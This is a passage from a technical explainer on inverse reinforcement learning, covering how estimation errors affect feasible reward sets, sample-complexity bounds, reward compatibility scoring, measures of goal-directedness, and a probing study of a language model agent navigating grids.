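Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows the agent's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate both by counting, for example, how often the agent goes right in A and how often going right leads to B. If the observer then computes the feasible set as though these frequencies were exact, any error in them carries over to the set.

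### How errors in the data affect the set

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues worked out the size of this effect for rewards on state-action pairs. For every reward r in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains a reward r̂ such that, for each state and action,

|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ policy error + γ |Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)|

Here p̂ is the estimated transition probability. The policy error is at most the penalty ζ(s, a) if the observer wrongly thinks the agent takes action a in s, and zero otherwise. It depends on which actions the agent takes, not on how often. If the agent is deterministic, one observation in each state is enough. If it acts randomly, the observer can miss rare actions. The observer needs to watch about 300 visits to a state to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that the agent takes there 1% of the time.

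Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hausdorff distance to compare the estimated set of reward functions with the true set. For each reward function in one set, they find the nearest one in the other, measuring the gap between two functions by their largest difference in any entry. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps in either direction. Lindner and colleagues liken the two directions to recall and precision, since the estimated set should contain every true explanation and no false ones. The rewards must be bounded, for example between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling them up could make the distance infinite.

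Suppose the observer of the corridor wrongly believes that moves to the right succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave the agent in place. With state-only rewards, the condition for leaving A changes from a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c to a ≤ 0.11b + 0.89c, and b ≤ c stays the same. With rewards between −1 and 1, the distance between the two sets is only about 0.018.

The set of state-only rewards is more sensitive to estimation errors when two actions have almost the same effect. Metelli and colleagues prove this with an example that also works in the corridor. Suppose an agent in B pulls one of two levers, collects the reward of the cell it lands in, and stops. The first lever sends it to C with a probability of 51% and to A otherwise, and the second sends it to either with equal probability. If the agent pulls the first lever, then c ≥ a. But an observer who estimates the 51% as 49% will conclude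 that a ≥ c. If the true rewards are 1 in C and −1 in A, the nearest rewards in the estimated set are 0 in both, so the distance is at least 1. The distance stays that large even if the true and estimated probabilities are much closer to 50%.

Rewards on state-action pairs avoid this problem because a bonus of 0.02 for pulling the first lever would explain the choice. The state-only assumption rules out such bonuses, which makes it easier to infer preferences over states from exact data but makes the inference more sensitive to errors. A small error may also leave the estimated set empty if the method requires a minimum gap between the best action and the alternatives.

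### How many samples the set requires

Metelli and colleagues' 2023 bounds therefore apply to rewards on state-action pairs. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and let the observer test any action in any state. Each test reveals one next state and one action of the agent. In the hardest environments, every algorithm needs a number of tests at least proportional to

H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

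S is the number of states, A the number of actions in each, and H the number of steps. The estimated set must be within a distance ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving ε quadruples the number of tests. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the factor of H³ in the number of tests becomes H².

Testing every action equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and large constants. For 20 states, three actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 9,700 tests, while the guarantee for equal testing requires over a billion. Easy environments need far fewer tests. An observer who knows that the three-cell corridor is deterministic needs only seven, one for each action in each cell.

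The bound grows with the square of S because the whole set has to be accurate. For a single reward function, the observer only needs the average value of the next state, but for all of them at once, the observer needs the full list of transition probabilities. The 2021 paper set an easier target, comparing one chosen reward from each set by the action values it gives in a second environment. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of tests was then at most proportional to

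γ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

This grows only in proportion to S, but raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. The result assumes that every reward that fits in the first environment also fits in the second. Adding the wall between B and C to the corridor breaks this assumption.

Observers often can't test a state without first reaching it. Lindner and colleagues let the learner explore from a fixed start and prove a bound proportional to H⁵SA/ε². In their example, a person recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The person may still prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach, so the learner has to explore the paths before it can interpret the advice.

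### Learning from recordings

An observer who has only recordings can't run tests. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, gave the first efficient algorithms for this setting, which need close to the fewest samples possible. But Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that the guarantees depend on how well the recordings cover the environment. If an action never appears in the recordings, more data of the same kind won't reveal what it does.

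Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore estimate two sets. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the observed behavior no matter what the unseen actions do, and the outer set contains those that fit it for at least one possible effect of those actions. Suppose the observer has only recordings of the walk from A to C and doesn't know what the other actions do. The unseen action in A might lead straight to C, in which case an agent that prefers C to B should have taken it. If rewards depend only on the state, the inner set contains the rewards with a ≤ b = c. The outer set contains every reward function, since the unseen actions might have the same effects as the observed ones. The observer can therefore no longer conclude that the agent prefers C to A and B, as it could when it knew the layout.

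### Why the feasible set does not scale

A bound that grows with the square of the number of states is impractical for large environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning often avoids this problem by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a few known features. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati et al.) proves that this assumption isn't enough to make the feasible set learnable.

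Their proof uses an environment with a single feature and a single decision. It is like a building with S rooms, where the agent starts in a random room and either turns on the light or leaves it off. Turning it on gives a reward of θ, the same in every room, and leaving it off gives 0. Any θ from 0 to 1 fits if the agent would turn on the light in every room, but only θ = 0 fits if it would leave even one room dark, because the agent must then be indifferent. An observer who hasn't checked every room can't tell these cases apart, so a million rooms require at least a million observations.

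The obstacle is that the observer does not know the policy. *Reward Compatibility* notes that *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) gives an algorithm that needs a number of samples that does not depend on the number of states, but the observer must already know the policy everywhere. Without that knowledge, the impossibility result holds even for imperfect agents whose loss lies in a known range.

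The example also shows how strict exact optimality is. An agent that turns on 999,999 lights out of a million seems to want them on, but the feasible set excludes θ = 1 just as it excludes θ = −1.

### Reward compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a score. A reward function's *non-compatibility* is the best return that any policy could achieve under it, minus the return of the observed policy:

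C(r) = J\*(r) − J_E(r)

The feasible set consists of the rewards that score 0. In the building, θ = 1 scores one millionth if the agent leaves one room dark. The paper uses undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, but the same definition works for the corridor with γ = 0.9. For an agent that starts in A, the scores are:

| Rewards in A, B, C | Best return | Return of the observed walk | Score |
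|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The rewards (1, 0, 0) explain the agent's behavior very poorly, because the agent gives up nine tenths of the return available from staying in A. But (0.1, 0, 0) expresses the same preferences and scores only 0.9, because scaling down the rewards scales down the score. If the observer accepts every reward function that scores at most 1, every ranking of the cells will match some accepted function, so no preference will be necessary.

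Fixing the scale solves this problem. If the highest and lowest rewards must differ by exactly 1, every reward function that scores at most 1 puts C within 0.13 of the best cell. The observer can then conclude that C is close to the best, though not that it is the best.

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without any particular reward in mind. Given a candidate reward function, it estimates the agent's return from recorded runs and the best possible return from the exploration data. It accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of runs it needs are at most proportional to:

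| Environment | Recorded runs of the agent | Exploration runs |
|---|---|---|
| small, listed state by state | H³SA log(1/δ) / ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| linear in d features | H³d log(1/δ) / ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

Here ε is the permitted error in the score. The second row doesn't contain S, so the method can work even with infinitely many states. A short list of candidates further reduces the number of recorded runs needed. About 1,200 runs are enough to score five candidates to within 1 with 95% confidence, for rewards between 0 and 1 over ten steps.

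The algorithm only tests explanations that somebody has already proposed. It also can't make up for missing data on actions that nobody has tried. If the observer has only recordings of the walk to C, the score of (0, 0, 1) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, depending on whether an unseen action in A leads straight to C.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Trained agents are seldom exactly optimal, so an observer may also want to know how strongly their behaviour points to a goal. Matt MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They take a candidate utility function U and consider soft-optimal policies for U at every level of precision β. The score is

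max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(action \| state) − log(1 / number of actions) ) ]

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions. It measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and the cheese is on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2 = 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score.

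The score is higher for goals that are harder to achieve by chance. Suppose a corridor agent starts in A, moves twice to reach C, and cares only about where it ends up. A random agent takes this route one time in six, so the goal of ending in C scores log 6 = 1.79. Two other routes also achieve the goal of ending in either B or C, so that goal scores only log 2 = 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues found this pattern in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind may blow the agent towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each size. As the goal grew, the policy's score for the true reward fell. When they used a small neural network to search for the best-scoring utility function, the score stayed high. This was because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted them better. The goal that best predicts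 an agent's behaviour can therefore differ from the one it was optimised for.

In another test, they made a policy act randomly between 10% and 90% of the time, and the score fell towards zero as the randomness increased. This supports using the score to measure how strongly behaviour indicates some goal. The score can't show whether the agent seeks or avoids that goal, because β may be negative, so an agent that avoids the cheese every time also scores 0.69. The score also depends on what the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes.

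### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a trained agent in small grids and examined its internal activity. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with six wall densities. For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each.

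The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. The agent also achieved the intermediate goal of collecting a key and opening a door in every run that required it.

Tests with useless keys were more revealing. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, it took the one with a key 67.3% of the time. An observer who assumed the agent was optimal would have to conclude that it values keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. This could be a preference for keys or a mistaken belief that they help, and an observer can't tell which from the moves alone.

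To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The best general probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions but often missed walls. The researchers then computed the optimal moves on this decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

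| Wall density | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (a maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. Judged from behaviour alone, these moves would have looked like noise or a weak preference for the goal, but the agent may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the grid.

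The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Some matches must be due to chance, since about half of all moves bring an agent closer to a goal that lies diagonally across an open grid. The match was weakest in mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes. Over all moves, the decoded map predicted the agent's behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did. Altering the model's activity at a single layer didn't change its moves, so the probes show that the information was present but not that the model used it.

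The researchers told the agent its goal, so the study doesn't test whether an observer could have inferred it. Arghal and colleagues argue that language models are unlikely to satisfy the assumptions under which experiments can identify a goal, such as optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation to new environments.

### Labelled beliefs and language models

Training on agents with known beliefs and desires is another way to separate the two. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walked to 24 places. Each pedestrian had fixed tastes and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. A neural network learned to infer these tastes and beliefs from past walks, partly by detecting when someone had stopped visiting a favourite place. Changing the inferred tastes moved the predicted destinations towards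 places that suited the new ones, and marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination.

The network was trained using the simulator's record of every pedestrian's true beliefs and tastes, which it needed, and no such record exists for a language model. Doering and colleagues don't claim that behaviour alone would have been enough.

So far, we have learned more from IRL about how to train language models than about what they prefer. For instance, the reward inferred in the test with arithmetic tools was useful for ranking answers, but that doesn't show that any of the demonstrators wanted correct answers.

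A language model's text is also especially poor evidence of its preferences over states. If the state is all the text so far, the environment is a tree of the kind Steve Byrnes described, in which any behaviour counts as coherent. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output would reveal little. The observer has to choose some other outcome the model might prefer, such as a working program, and then check whether the model still achieves it when it has to use a different method.
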